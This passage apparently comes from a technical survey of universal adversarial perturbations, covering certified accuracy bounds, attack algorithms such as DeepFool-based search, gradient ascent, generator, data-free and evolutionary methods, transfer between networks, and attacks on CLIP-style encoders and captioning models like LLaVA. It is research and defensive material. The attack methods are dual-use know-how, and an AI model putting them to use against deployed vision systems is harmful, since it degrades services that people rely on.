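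An appendix to that paper reports results for k = 20, 30 and 50 on MNIST and for k = 15, 20 and 25 on CIFAR-10. They seem to improve steadily with k. For an MNIST network with standard training and a budget of 0.08, the paper's own method gives 26.5%, 31.0% and 34.4%. But these are population bounds, with t\* already subtracted, and t\* falls from 27.5 points to 16.6 between k = 20 and k = 50. Adding it back gives the certified accuracy on the samples themselves:

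| Method | k = 20 | k = 30 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 38.5% | 37.3% | 35.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 48.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The paper's own method | 54.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% |

The paper's own method therefore does slightly worse on the larger sets, and the apparent improvement is due to the shrinking correction. The larger sets seem to have contained harder images by chance, which helps to explain the worse results. Scores in the top row also fall, even though that method treats each image separately and should score the same on average for every k.

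Comparing gains over that baseline is fairer, since all three methods were given the same images. Across the five MNIST networks in the appendix, the average gain for Zeng and colleagues' method rises from 3.3 points at k = 20 to 4.9 at k = 30 and 6.8 at k = 50, in line with the monotonicity result. The gain for the paper's own method is larger but changes little, at 13.0, 14.2 and 13.8 points, possibly because six images make up a smaller share of a set of 50 than of a set of 20. On CIFAR-10, where the sets are smaller, both gains increase between k = 15 and k = 25, from 3.5 to 5.5 points for Zeng and colleagues' method and from 7.3 to 9.1 for the paper's.

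The population bounds in this appendix are also lower than they need to be. Each is an average over ten random sets, yet the paper subtracts the correction for a single set. The argument for the guarantee also holds for the average of ten sets, because each set's worst-case accuracy is at most its accuracy under v\*. If the draws are independent, ten sets of 20 count as 200 images, for which t\* is about 8 points. The bound for the network in the table would then be 46% at k = 20 instead of 26.5%.

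### Why attackers need new images

A low minimum accuracy on the sample makes a certificate more conservative, which is harmless. But it overstates the strength of an attack, because a perturbation fitted to a few images works better on those images than on others.

Suppose the four example images are equally common in the population and the attacker always uses full strength, so d is either 1, which causes the dogs to be misclassified, or −1, which does the same to the cats. Either way, accuracy on the population is 50%. An attacker who collects a sample of images will choose the value that causes more errors on them, so the measured accuracy is the share of the rarer animal in the sample. This averages 25% for samples of two images, about 46% for 100 images, and about 48.7% for 1,000, although the attack is equally strong in every case.

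This attacker chooses between two perturbations. A real attacker sets thousands of pixel values and can fit a small sample much more closely, so the difference may be larger.

The accuracy that an attacker measures on the fitted images is still a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy for those images, but not for the population. Researchers can therefore compare it directly with a certificate for the same images. To get an upper bound for the population, they have to fix the perturbation and then test it on held-out images, which played no part in the search. The perturbation then doesn't depend on the images used to measure its effect, so the accuracy is again an average of independent zeros and ones. With 1,000 held-out images, the measured accuracy plus about 3.5 points is an upper bound for the population at 90% confidence.

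Mak and colleagues recommend the same procedure for testing a plan, and they combine its bound with one on the opposite side. If a certificate and a held-out attack test each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the true worst case lies between the two bounds with at least 90% confidence. Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2017) observe in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* that a sample gives better bounds on the best achievable value than the quality of the solution found on it would suggest.

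Held-out images also become less useful as a test when they are reused. An attacker who tries a hundred perturbations on the same held-out set and reports the most damaging one has fitted the perturbation to that set too, and needs another set to measure how much damage it does.

### When the images themselves change

All these guarantees assume that the sample and the future images are drawn independently from the same population. Video frames are often not independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A thousand frames from one car journey may contain no more information than a few dozen unrelated photographs, in which case a correction of 3.5 points is far too small.

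A change in the kind of images is more serious, because Zeng and colleagues' theorem then gives no guarantee, however large the original sample was. For example, a network certified on daytime photographs may later operate at night or receive its pictures from a different camera. In the four-image example, a sample of 1,000 from a population with equal numbers of cats and dogs would typically guarantee an accuracy of about 45%. If the classifier were then used at an animal shelter where 90% of the animals were cats, a shared perturbation of d = −0.8 would reduce its accuracy to 10%. More images from the original population would not reveal this, so the researcher would need a new sample from the shelter.

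## Attack experiments: searching for the worst shared perturbation

In an attack experiment, a researcher searches for a damaging shared perturbation and then measures a network's accuracy on new images with that perturbation added. The first widely used search method, from 2016, is simple enough to follow by hand.

### The 2016 algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues begin with a set of images, a budget and a target fooling rate. The perturbation v is zero at first. The algorithm goes through the images one at a time:

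1. Add v to the image. If the network's label has already changed, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δv, by Euclidean length, that pushes the perturbed image across the decision boundary.
3. Replace v with v + Δv.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't. Under the L∞ norm, this means cutting every value that is too large back to the limit.

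The algorithm makes full passes through the images, measuring the fooling rate on the set after each one, until the rate reaches the target. Solving step 2 exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the algorithm uses an approximation called DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear network, and repeats until the label changes.

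The algorithm does not look for the worst perturbation. It accepts any perturbation that reaches the target, and a step that changes one image's label can undo the effect on an earlier image. The four-image example from before shows how badly this can go. Suppose the algorithm visits the images in the order C, D, A, B:

| Image visited | Extra change | New d | Images now misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
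| C | −0.8 | −0.8 | A and C |
| D | +1.6 | 0.8 | B and D |
| A | −1.3 | −0.5 | A |
| B | +1.0 | 0.5 | B |

The pass ends at d = 0.5, with a fooling rate of 25%, and every later pass ends there too. The algorithm reached the worst case of 50% twice during the pass, but it checks the fooling rate only at the end. In the order A, B, C, D, it would have ended at d = 0.8 and found the worst case.

The order of the images also matters for real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images five times for GoogLeNet and got five quite different perturbations. The normalised inner product of any two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.1.

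### The ImageNet experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted perturbations to 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. They attacked six of the best-known networks of the time, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, or roughly 4% of the largest value in an average image (about 250).

| Network | Fooling rate on the fitted images | Fooling rate on new images |
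|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The rates on new images are almost the same as on the fitted ones, so 10,000 images were enough to prevent serious overfitting. Even a perturbation fitted to only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on the validation set.

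However, these figures are out of date as measurements of the networks, because later attacks with the same budget do much more damage. The difference is greatest when the attacker has few images.

### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Most later attacks maximise the average loss over the fitting images, the objective given earlier for a universal attacker. The attacker starts from a random v and runs projected gradient descent as on a single image, but averages the gradients over a batch of perhaps 125 images before each step, then moves to the next batch. Each step is therefore a compromise between all the images in the batch, and no longer a step for one image that might spoil the result for the others.

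*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares several attacks of this type with the 2016 algorithm, using a budget of 10/255 and the same 50,000 test images. It measures the loss against the label the network gave the clean image, so the attack tries to change that label whether or not it was correct.

| Attack | VGG-16, 10,000 fitting images | VGG-16, 500 | ResNet-152, 10,000 | ResNet-152, 500 |
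|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 75.4% | 26.7% | 57.4% | 18.0% |
| GAP (generator network) | 84.6% | 57.8% | 73.8% | 46.7% |
| SPGD (plain gradient ascent) | 92.8% | 73.1% | 90.3% | 18.9% |
| SGA | 97.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 43.0% |
| AT-UAP | 96.7% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| DM-UAP | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

The last three attacks are refinements of plain gradient ascent. SGA combines the gradients of many small batches into one estimate before it changes v. AT-UAP makes the fitting images harder to attack. Before each update, it alters every image slightly so that the network classifies it more confidently, and then looks for a v that works on the altered images. DM-UAP, which is Zhang and colleagues' own method, does this to the network as well:

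max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε of the average of L(θ\*, x\* + v, y)

Here θ\* are the network's weights after ten small adjustments that lower the loss on the current batch, and x\* is the image after ten further adjustments of the same kind. The allowed adjustments grow during the search, so the problem starts easy and gets harder. The attacker tests the finished perturbation on the original network and images. On VGG-16, this search took 2 hours and 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for plain gradient ascent.

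On ResNet-152, the extra work raises the fooling rate from 18.9% to 83.9% with 500 images but gains little with 10,000. The plain attack may do poorly with 500 images partly because it takes too few steps. Zhang and colleagues describe 20 passes in batches of 125. If every attack used these settings, it made 80 updates with 500 images and 1,600 with 10,000.

The table also shows how much an attack's results depend on how it is run. The 2016 algorithm changed 84.0% of ResNet-152's labels in the original experiment and 57.4% in this one, with the same budget and the same number of fitting images. The two groups may have used different copies of the network or different settings.

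### Generator networks

GAP and NAG, both from 2018, add a second neural network, the generator, which turns a list of numbers z into a perturbation. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights w, not the pixel values directly:

max over w of the average of L(xᵢ + G(z; w), yᵢ)

Scaling or clipping keeps the output within the budget. A trained generator can also produce many different perturbations from different values of z, which is the main purpose of NAG.

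The figures that Zhang and colleagues collected from the original papers don't show that generator methods are consistently stronger. NAG changed 90.4% of GoogLeNet's labels, compared with 78.9% for the 2016 algorithm, but its 77.6% on VGG-16 was slightly below the older result. Across the five networks in the comparison, every refined gradient attack has a higher average than either generator method.

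### Attacks without any images

An attacker may know a network but have no suitable images. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the loss with something that doesn't need them. A network's layers respond to an input with lists of numbers called activations, and the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes these as large as possible in every layer:

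max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε of log‖A₁(z + v)‖₂ + … + log‖A_L(z + v)‖₂

A₁ to A_L are the activations of the L layers, and z is random noise that stands in for an image. When the attacker adds v to a real photograph, the inflated activations interfere with the features that the network would normally extract. The objective doesn't use labels, so it is only indirectly related to accuracy. Mopuri and colleagues found that replacing the noise with real images raised fooling rates by 22 percentage points on average. Using only the mean and range of image values raised them by about 10 points.

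Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that a half-finished perturbation can supply images for its own fitting. A network labelled one of their perturbations "safe" but labelled cropped regions of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their attack, PSP-UAP, therefore adds noise to the current perturbation, cuts out random regions, enlarges them and uses them as images to fit the perturbation. It also rotates, rescales or shuffles these images, and gives more weight to those the perturbation has affected least.

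At 10/255, PSP-UAP has an average fooling rate of 90.0% on five ImageNet networks, compared with 70.9% for the 2018 method. On ResNet-152 it reaches 85.7%, slightly more than DM-UAP achieved with 500 real images. Lacking images therefore does little to hinder an attacker who has the network, at least for older convolutional networks like these.

### Evolutionary search

All the methods so far need gradients. An evolutionary search only needs the network's answers. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, keep a population of candidate perturbations and score each on a batch of images. They draw small random groups from the population and let the best of each group become a parent. A child takes each pixel value from one of two parents at random, and a few values then change at random. The score to maximise is:

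misclassification rate − λ · max(0, ‖v‖ − ε)

The first term counts errors directly. Gradient methods can't use this count because it doesn't change when a pixel changes by a tiny amount, so they use a loss that may favour the wrong perturbation. The second term penalises the perturbation's size, and the limit ε shrinks as the search goes on.

After 64 generations, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. These figures aren't comparable with those at 10/255, because the penalty only discourages large perturbations. A single pixel value may change by up to one standard deviation of that value across the training images, which is usually several times 10/255 for photographs.

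### Transfer between networks

A perturbation fitted to one network often works on others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six perturbations on all six networks. Each row of this table is the network to which they fitted the perturbation, and each column is the network they attacked with it:

| Fitted to | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
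| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

Each perturbation changes at least 39% of the labels on every network tested. Transfer works best between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and it isn't symmetric. The VGG-16 perturbation changes 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, but the GoogLeNet perturbation changes only 39.2% of VGG-16's. An attacker who doesn't know the target network would do better to fit the perturbation to a VGG network than to GoogLeNet.

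Newer attacks transfer better to other networks. Lee and colleagues fitted a perturbation to ResNet-152 without using any images, and it changed 88.6% of VGG-16's labels and 76.0% of GoogLeNet's. The best image-based attack in their comparison, SGA, changed 81.8% and 64.1%, although it was stronger on ResNet-152 itself. Fitting v very closely to one network can evidently make it less effective against others.

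Another remedy is to fit v to several networks at once by averaging their losses. Zhang and colleagues did this with AlexNet and VGG-16, using 10,000 images. The resulting perturbation changed 51.5% of the labels predicted by ResNet-152, which was not used in the search.

### Measurements on newer networks

Much of the evidence above concerns networks designed between 2012 and 2015. These networks are useful for comparing attacks because many researchers have tested them, but few people would choose them for a new product.

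Lee and colleagues also attacked two designs from 2022 at 10/255. Their perturbation changed 86.6% of the labels from ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. This is about the same as for ResNet-152, so newer convolutional networks are not necessarily more robust. The same method changed only 9.5% of the labels from DeiT3, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch influences the others.

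That could mean that transformers are much more robust, but other measurements don't support so simple a conclusion. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested networks that had first learned from ImageNet images without labels. They report the share of clean accuracy that each network lost under universal attacks:

| Training method | Convolutional network (ResNet-50) | Vision transformer |
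|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 36% | 64% |
| DINO | 44% | 38% (a model about four times as large) |
| Ordinary training with labels | 50% | not tested |

The transformer is much weaker than the convolutional network with one training method and somewhat stronger with the other, so the training method seems to matter at least as much as the design. Longer training also raised accuracy under universal attacks a little, from 41% to 48% for the MoCo v3 ResNet and from 33% to 40% for a similar network trained with SwAV.

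Many current systems use image encoders trained with text. CLIP, the best-known example, converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its description are close together. It can classify an image by comparing it with sentences such as "an image of a dog", without any training on the specific classes. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for one perturbation that would work on many such encoders. They minimised the average similarity between each image's embeddings with and without v, so they needed neither labels nor classes.

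They fitted v to a pool of 64 encoders. To save computing time, they used only 16 at each step, chosen mostly from those that the current perturbation had affected least. They then tested v, at a budget of 12/255, on nine encoders outside the pool. On ImageNet, these encoders lost an average of 63.4% of their clean accuracy, so one that started at 70% would be left with about 26%. The loss was 31.2% with one encoder in the pool, 56.0% with 16, and 62.8% with 32, so doubling the pool to 64 added little. The best earlier attack in their comparison caused a loss of 40.4%.

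On CIFAR-10 the nine encoders lost 87.6% of their accuracy, although the attackers had fitted v only to ImageNet images. The same perturbation also affected BLIP2 and LLaVA-7B, larger systems that write about pictures. On one set of photographs, it reduced a standard caption-quality score by 64% for BLIP2 and 30% for LLaVA-7B.

*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) extends such attacks to systems that answer questions about several images at once. The attack fits a small set of perturbations, again at 12/255, and adds them to only some of the images in a question. Because different images receive different perturbations, its success rates don't measure accuracy under one shared perturbation.

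These studies give a rough picture of attacks at budgets of 10/255 to 12/255. With full access and enough images, attackers change more than 90% of the labels predicted by older undefended convolutional networks. They can remove more than half the accuracy of encoders trained with text without access to the encoder. Results for vision transformers vary too much between attacks and training methods for any single figure to be representative. A later section covers networks trained to resist shared perturbations.

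### What an attack result proves

Worst-case shared accuracy is a minimum over all allowed perturbations, so it can't be higher than the accuracy under any one of them:

worst-case shared accuracy ≤ accuracy under v, for every v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

Any perturbation v within the budget gives a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy, as long as the researcher measures accuracy correctly. This holds even if v came from a faulty program, another network or a lucky guess. The bound applies to the images tested, and extending it to the population requires new images and the correction described earlier.

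After the attacker adds v, some pixel values may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the program clips them back into that range, a bright image and a dark one no longer undergo exactly the same change. A certificate for pure addition and an attack with clipping therefore address slightly different problems.

A fooling rate gives a weaker bound on worst-case accuracy than a measured accuracy does. ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of about 78%. By the formula given earlier, DM-UAP's fooling rate of 92.9% means that accuracy under the perturbation is at most 29%. Plain gradient ascent with 500 images achieved a fooling rate of 18.9%, which implies an accuracy of at most 97%. This second bound doesn't help, because worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the clean accuracy of 78%.

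If a researcher runs several attacks, the lowest resulting accuracy is the best upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues report averages over attacks, which are valid but looser upper bounds, so the worst-case accuracy of their networks may be much lower than those averages.

Combining attacks image by image would be a mistake, however, because it can understate the worst-case accuracy under one shared perturbation. Researchers testing per-input robustness often count an image as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds on it. Doing this in the four-image example with d = 0.8 and d = −0.8 would count all four images as failures and give an accuracy of 0%. But no single d makes all four fail, and the true worst case is 50%.

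A failed attack does not show that a network is robust to shared perturbations. With only 500 images, the 2016 algorithm and plain gradient ascent each left more than 80% of ResNet-152's labels unchanged, but DM-UAP changed 84% of the labels with the same images and the same budget.

### Checking for a weak attack

Researchers can't prove that an attack has found the worst perturbation, but they can often show that it hasn't.

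A simple precaution is to start the search several times from different random perturbations, because the result can depend on the starting point. In the four-image example, the gradients from the two cats and the two dogs cancel at d = 0, so the gradient of the average loss is zero. An attack that started there would never move, and would report an accuracy of 100%. From almost any other starting point, it would find the worst case.

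Agreement between restarts is weak evidence that an attack has found the worst perturbation. Lee and colleagues ran each attack five times. On ResNet-152, an older method called TRM-UAP gave an average fooling rate of 67.5% with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, while their own method reached 85.7%. All five runs of the older attack had missed a much more damaging perturbation by about the same amount.

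No attack is best on every model. TRM-UAP changed more labels than PSP-UAP on GoogLeNet (85.3% against 81.4%), but PSP-UAP changed more on ResNet-152. It is therefore better to try attacks that work in different ways.

Perturbations fitted to other networks can be added to the test without a new search. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so if a borrowed perturbation does more damage, the direct attack is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' results with 500 images, plain gradient ascent on ResNet-152 changed 18.9% of that network's labels, but the perturbation that the same method found for AlexNet changed 28.1% of ResNet-152's labels.

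Raising the budget also tests the search, because the highest possible fooling rate can't fall when the budget grows. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on the MobileNet-v3 network, TRM-UAP's fooling rate fell from 79.7% at 8/255 to 73.1% at 10/255, then rose to 96.7% at 16/255. The perturbation found at 8/255 is also allowed at 10/255, so the search at 10/255 missed a better perturbation than the one it returned.

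At the largest budget, the worst-case accuracy is known in advance. If the attacker can add 1 to every pixel value, and values above 1 are clipped to 1, every image becomes plain white. The network must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy with 1,000 equally common classes is 0.1%. If accuracy under an attack is much higher than that at this budget, the program probably has an error or the search stopped too early. Running the search for more steps or with more images will often show which.

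These checks also help interpret the low figure for DeiT3. The perturbation Lee and colleagues fitted to DeiT3 changed 9.5% of its labels, but the one they fitted to ConvNeXt-B changed 13.9% of DeiT3's labels, so the direct attack was not close to the worst case. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because they designed the method for convolutional networks. DeiT3 may still be unusually robust, but a fooling rate of 9.5% is not good evidence of that.

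## Why one perturbation can fool many images

Most small changes to an image don't alter the label a network gives it, so a single change that fools the network on thousands of images must exploit something those images have in common. On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a random perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000, on the 0-to-255 scale, changed only 10% of the labels, while a perturbation of the same length found by their search changed about 85%. Researchers have two main explanations for this. One is based on the shape of the decision boundary around each image, and the other treats the perturbation as a strong pattern that the network recognises.

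### Arrows to the nearest boundary

In the space of all possible images, the smallest change that moves an image to the decision boundary is an arrow from the image to the nearest point of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this arrow for each image, scaled it to length 1, and used the scaled arrows as the columns of a matrix.

The singular values of this matrix measure how well the arrows line up. For any direction, we can measure how far each arrow extends along it, square these numbers and add them up. The largest total that any direction gives is the square of the first singular value. Each later singular value comes from the same search, limited to directions at right angles to all those already found. If a hundred arrows of length 1 are identical, the first singular value is 10 and the rest are zero. If they are all at right angles to one another, all hundred singular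 values are 1.

If boundaries are flat, the first singular value, σ₁, limits the damage a shared perturbation can do. Suppose that each image has one flat boundary at distance 1, and that a perturbation of length ε fools M images. It must extend at least 1 along each of those M arrows, so the squares add up to at least M. They cannot add up to more than σ₁²ε², so:

M ≤ σ₁² · ε²

If a hundred images have identical arrows of length 1, a perturbation of length 1 can fool them all, but if the arrows are perpendicular to one another, even a perturbation of length 3 can fool at most nine.

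For CaffeNet, the singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random arrows, so a fairly small number of directions accounts for most of the arrows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues randomly combined the first 100 of these directions into a vector of length 2,000. Adding this vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of images that had played no part in the calculation, compared with 10% for a fully random vector.

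The effects of a random pattern mostly cancel, but they cancel less in a space with fewer dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random vector's component along any one arrow is typically about 1/55 of the vector's length, but it is about 1/10 if the vector is drawn from a 100-dimensional subspace that contains the arrows.

### Dominant labels

The wrong labels also tend to concentrate on certain classes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of all the classes, with a link from one class to another if most images of the first received the label of the second. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most links led to a single dominant label. Nobody chose these labels in advance, because the algorithm has no target label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesise that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, which makes them easy to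 reach from many images.

*FG-UAP* (2022), a paper on a later attack, reports that for every network tested, the most common label among the perturbed images was the label the network gave the perturbation alone. Another possible explanation, then, is that the network treats the perturbation as an example of that class.

### Boundaries that curve towards the image

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proved two theorems about when small universal perturbations must exist. For simplicity, both assume that every image is at distance 1 from its nearest decision boundary.

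The first theorem assumes that boundaries are flat near the images and that the arrows lie in a subspace of m dimensions. It then guarantees a vector v such that either adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images. If the arrows lie exactly in the subspace, the length of v is at most:

√(e · m) / δ, where e ≈ 2.718

With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, this is about 82 times the distance to the boundary. The choice between adding and subtracting is also a limitation, because a universal perturbation has a fixed sign. In the four-image example, one sign fools the dogs and the other fools the cats. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add that m is typically larger than the number of classes in deep networks, so the bound is too loose to explain why such small perturbations work.

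Curved decision boundaries help explain why one perturbation can fool many images. If the region with the correct label is a disc of radius 5 and the image is 1 unit from the edge, the shortest way out has length 1. A sideways step, at right angles to the shortest one, leaves the disc after 3 units, whether it goes left or right. If the boundary were flat, a sideways step would never cross it. When the boundaries around many images curve towards them along the same sideways direction, a single vector can fool all of these images, even if their shortest ways out point in opposite directions.

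The second theorem makes this precise. It assumes a subspace of m dimensions, shared by almost all images, in which the boundary curves towards the image by at least κ along most directions. For each image, at most a share β of the directions may fail this condition. A single vector then changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, and its length is at most:

(1/κ) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

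For the disc above, κ is 0.1 in the theorem's units. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2 as before, the bound is about 5.3 instead of 82. The proof also implies that random vectors from the subspace fool this many images on average, so an attacker who knows the subspace doesn't need to search further.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this prediction on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images and kept the subspace of directions along which it curved most strongly towards the images. When this subspace had few enough dimensions, the boundary also curved towards new images along most directions in it. Random vectors from the subspace changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images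 to do about as well. Random vectors of the same length from the subspace of arrows did worse.

This is good evidence that curvature can reveal damaging shared directions, at least in a small network. The theorem is less informative about networks in general, because it assumes the shared curvature without explaining where it comes from.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, do not use the decision boundary at all. They assume that the perturbation is small enough for a hidden layer, one between the pixels and the final scores, to respond almost linearly:

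f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x) v

Here f(x) is the layer's output, and J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each pixel value changes slightly. They stack the Jacobians of a batch of images and look for the v within the budget that disturbs the layer most across the batch. This v is a singular vector of the stacked matrix, and its singular value is the size of the disturbance per unit of v. They measure sizes with norms other than the Euclidean one, so this generalises the singular values above. They assume that a large disturbance in one layer will change the label.

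The best perturbations computed from only 64 images, with a size limit of 10/255, changed 60% of the labels predicted by VGG-19, 52% by VGG-16 and 44% by ResNet-50. With 16 images, the figure for VGG-19 was still 56%. An attacker can therefore find a weakness shared by many images without knowing where the decision boundaries are.

The results support the second assumption less well. In VGG-16, a layer with a singular value of 1,166 gave a fooling rate of 52%, while one with a singular value of 6,283 gave 50%. Khrulkov and Oseledets list the same four layers for both VGG networks. VGG-16 has the larger singular value in all four, but VGG-19 has the higher maximum fooling rate. The size of the disturbance in a layer is therefore a poor predictor of how many labels will change.

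### Images as noise on top of the perturbation

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that a universal perturbation contains strong features of some class. In their account, the image acts like noise on top of these features for a network, although people usually think of the perturbation as noise added to the image.

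Their experiment uses all 1,000 scores that VGG-19 computes for an input. They record the scores for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then calculate the correlation of each of the first two sets with the third. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The first check of the method used 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, with the two photographs in each pair added together. In 445 pairs, the sum received the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation.

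They then added different things to a photograph:

| Added to the photograph | What the scores of the sum resemble |
|---|---|
| Moderate random noise | The photograph (correlation 0.91) |
| A universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" | The perturbation, with almost no correlation with the photograph |
| A universal perturbation with no target | The perturbation, but less strongly |
| A perturbation made for that photograph alone | Mostly the photograph, though the label is wrong |

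The last row suggests that the two kinds of attack work differently. A per-input perturbation contains little that the network recognizes by itself, and it produces the wrong class only in combination with its image. A universal perturbation can't depend on the details of any one image, so it has to contain a pattern that influences the network by itself.

If images are only background noise, the attacker's choice of images shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for photographs, finding that targeted perturbations fitted to three unrelated photograph collections worked almost as well as those fitted to ImageNet. However, plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so real photographs do contribute something. The evidence is also weaker for untargeted perturbations, which matter more for worst-case accuracy.

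### Evidence between the accounts

Zhang and colleagues point out that neither their explanation nor their attack uses curvature. This doesn't rule curvature out, because the 2016 algorithm didn't use it either, yet its perturbations turned out to lie along strongly curved directions.

The curvature and feature accounts may describe the same directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, calculated the most strongly curved directions for each class and then moved images along them. One such direction, a faint diamond pattern, made a CIFAR-10 network label a deer and many other images "frog". The pattern worked whether they added or subtracted it, as the curvature account predicts, and it pushed images toward one class, as the feature account predicts. They also found that networks use these directions to classify ordinary images, so suppressing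 them lowers accuracy.

Measurements by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, complicate the curvature account. They noticed that the earlier curvature formula omits a division by the steepness of the margin, which affects the size of each curvature but not its sign. With a corrected formula, they found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks tend to curve away from nearby images when averaged over all directions. But every boundary point they examined also had directions in which the boundary curves toward the image, and the theorem needs only a small subspace of such directions shared across images. They also found that networks trained on adversarial examples have flatter boundaries, which fits the link between curvature and vulnerability. However, they chose directions for each image separately, so their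 results can't show whether different images share the curved directions.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, provide evidence for the feature account. They measured the entropy of each layer, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the deep layers, the perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. This would be expected if the perturbation's features take over. However, these were targeted perturbations, for which Zhang and colleagues also found the strongest effect.

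Sun and colleagues then retrained seven networks on images altered to have low entropy, and the average success rate of targeted attacks fell from 79% to 3%. The result is inconclusive, because training on altered images may also have flattened the decision boundaries, as adversarial training did in Paiton and colleagues' experiments.

A mathematical result suggests that some shared weaknesses come from the data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) considers two-layer ReLU networks trained on data that form clusters with nearly uncorrelated centres. It proves that training produces networks that classify new examples well but can be fooled by a small universal perturbation that depends only on the data distribution. Photographs are much less tidy than these clusters, so the proof does not establish that shared weaknesses arise this way in image classifiers.

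### Common and separate weaknesses

Whichever account is right, a shared perturbation exploits only part of what makes a network vulnerable. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured how much useful information perturbations contain. They gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the result. The perturbation was the only systematic link between image and label. They tested the new network on ordinary images from ten classes, where random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

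With a separate perturbation for each image, the new network reached 74.5% accuracy, but with universal perturbations it reached at most 23.2%. Accuracy fell as Park and colleagues used more images to compute each perturbation, from 57.4% with 8 images to 34.3% with 16 and 21.8% with 32. Most of the patterns that a per-input attacker can exploit are evidently of little use to an attacker who needs one perturbation for many images.

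Paiton and colleagues measured how many directions lead from a single image to a nearby decision boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they looked for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In an ordinary network, even the tenth direction reached the boundary for about nine images in ten within a Euclidean length of 0.25, which is half of RobustBench's usual limit.

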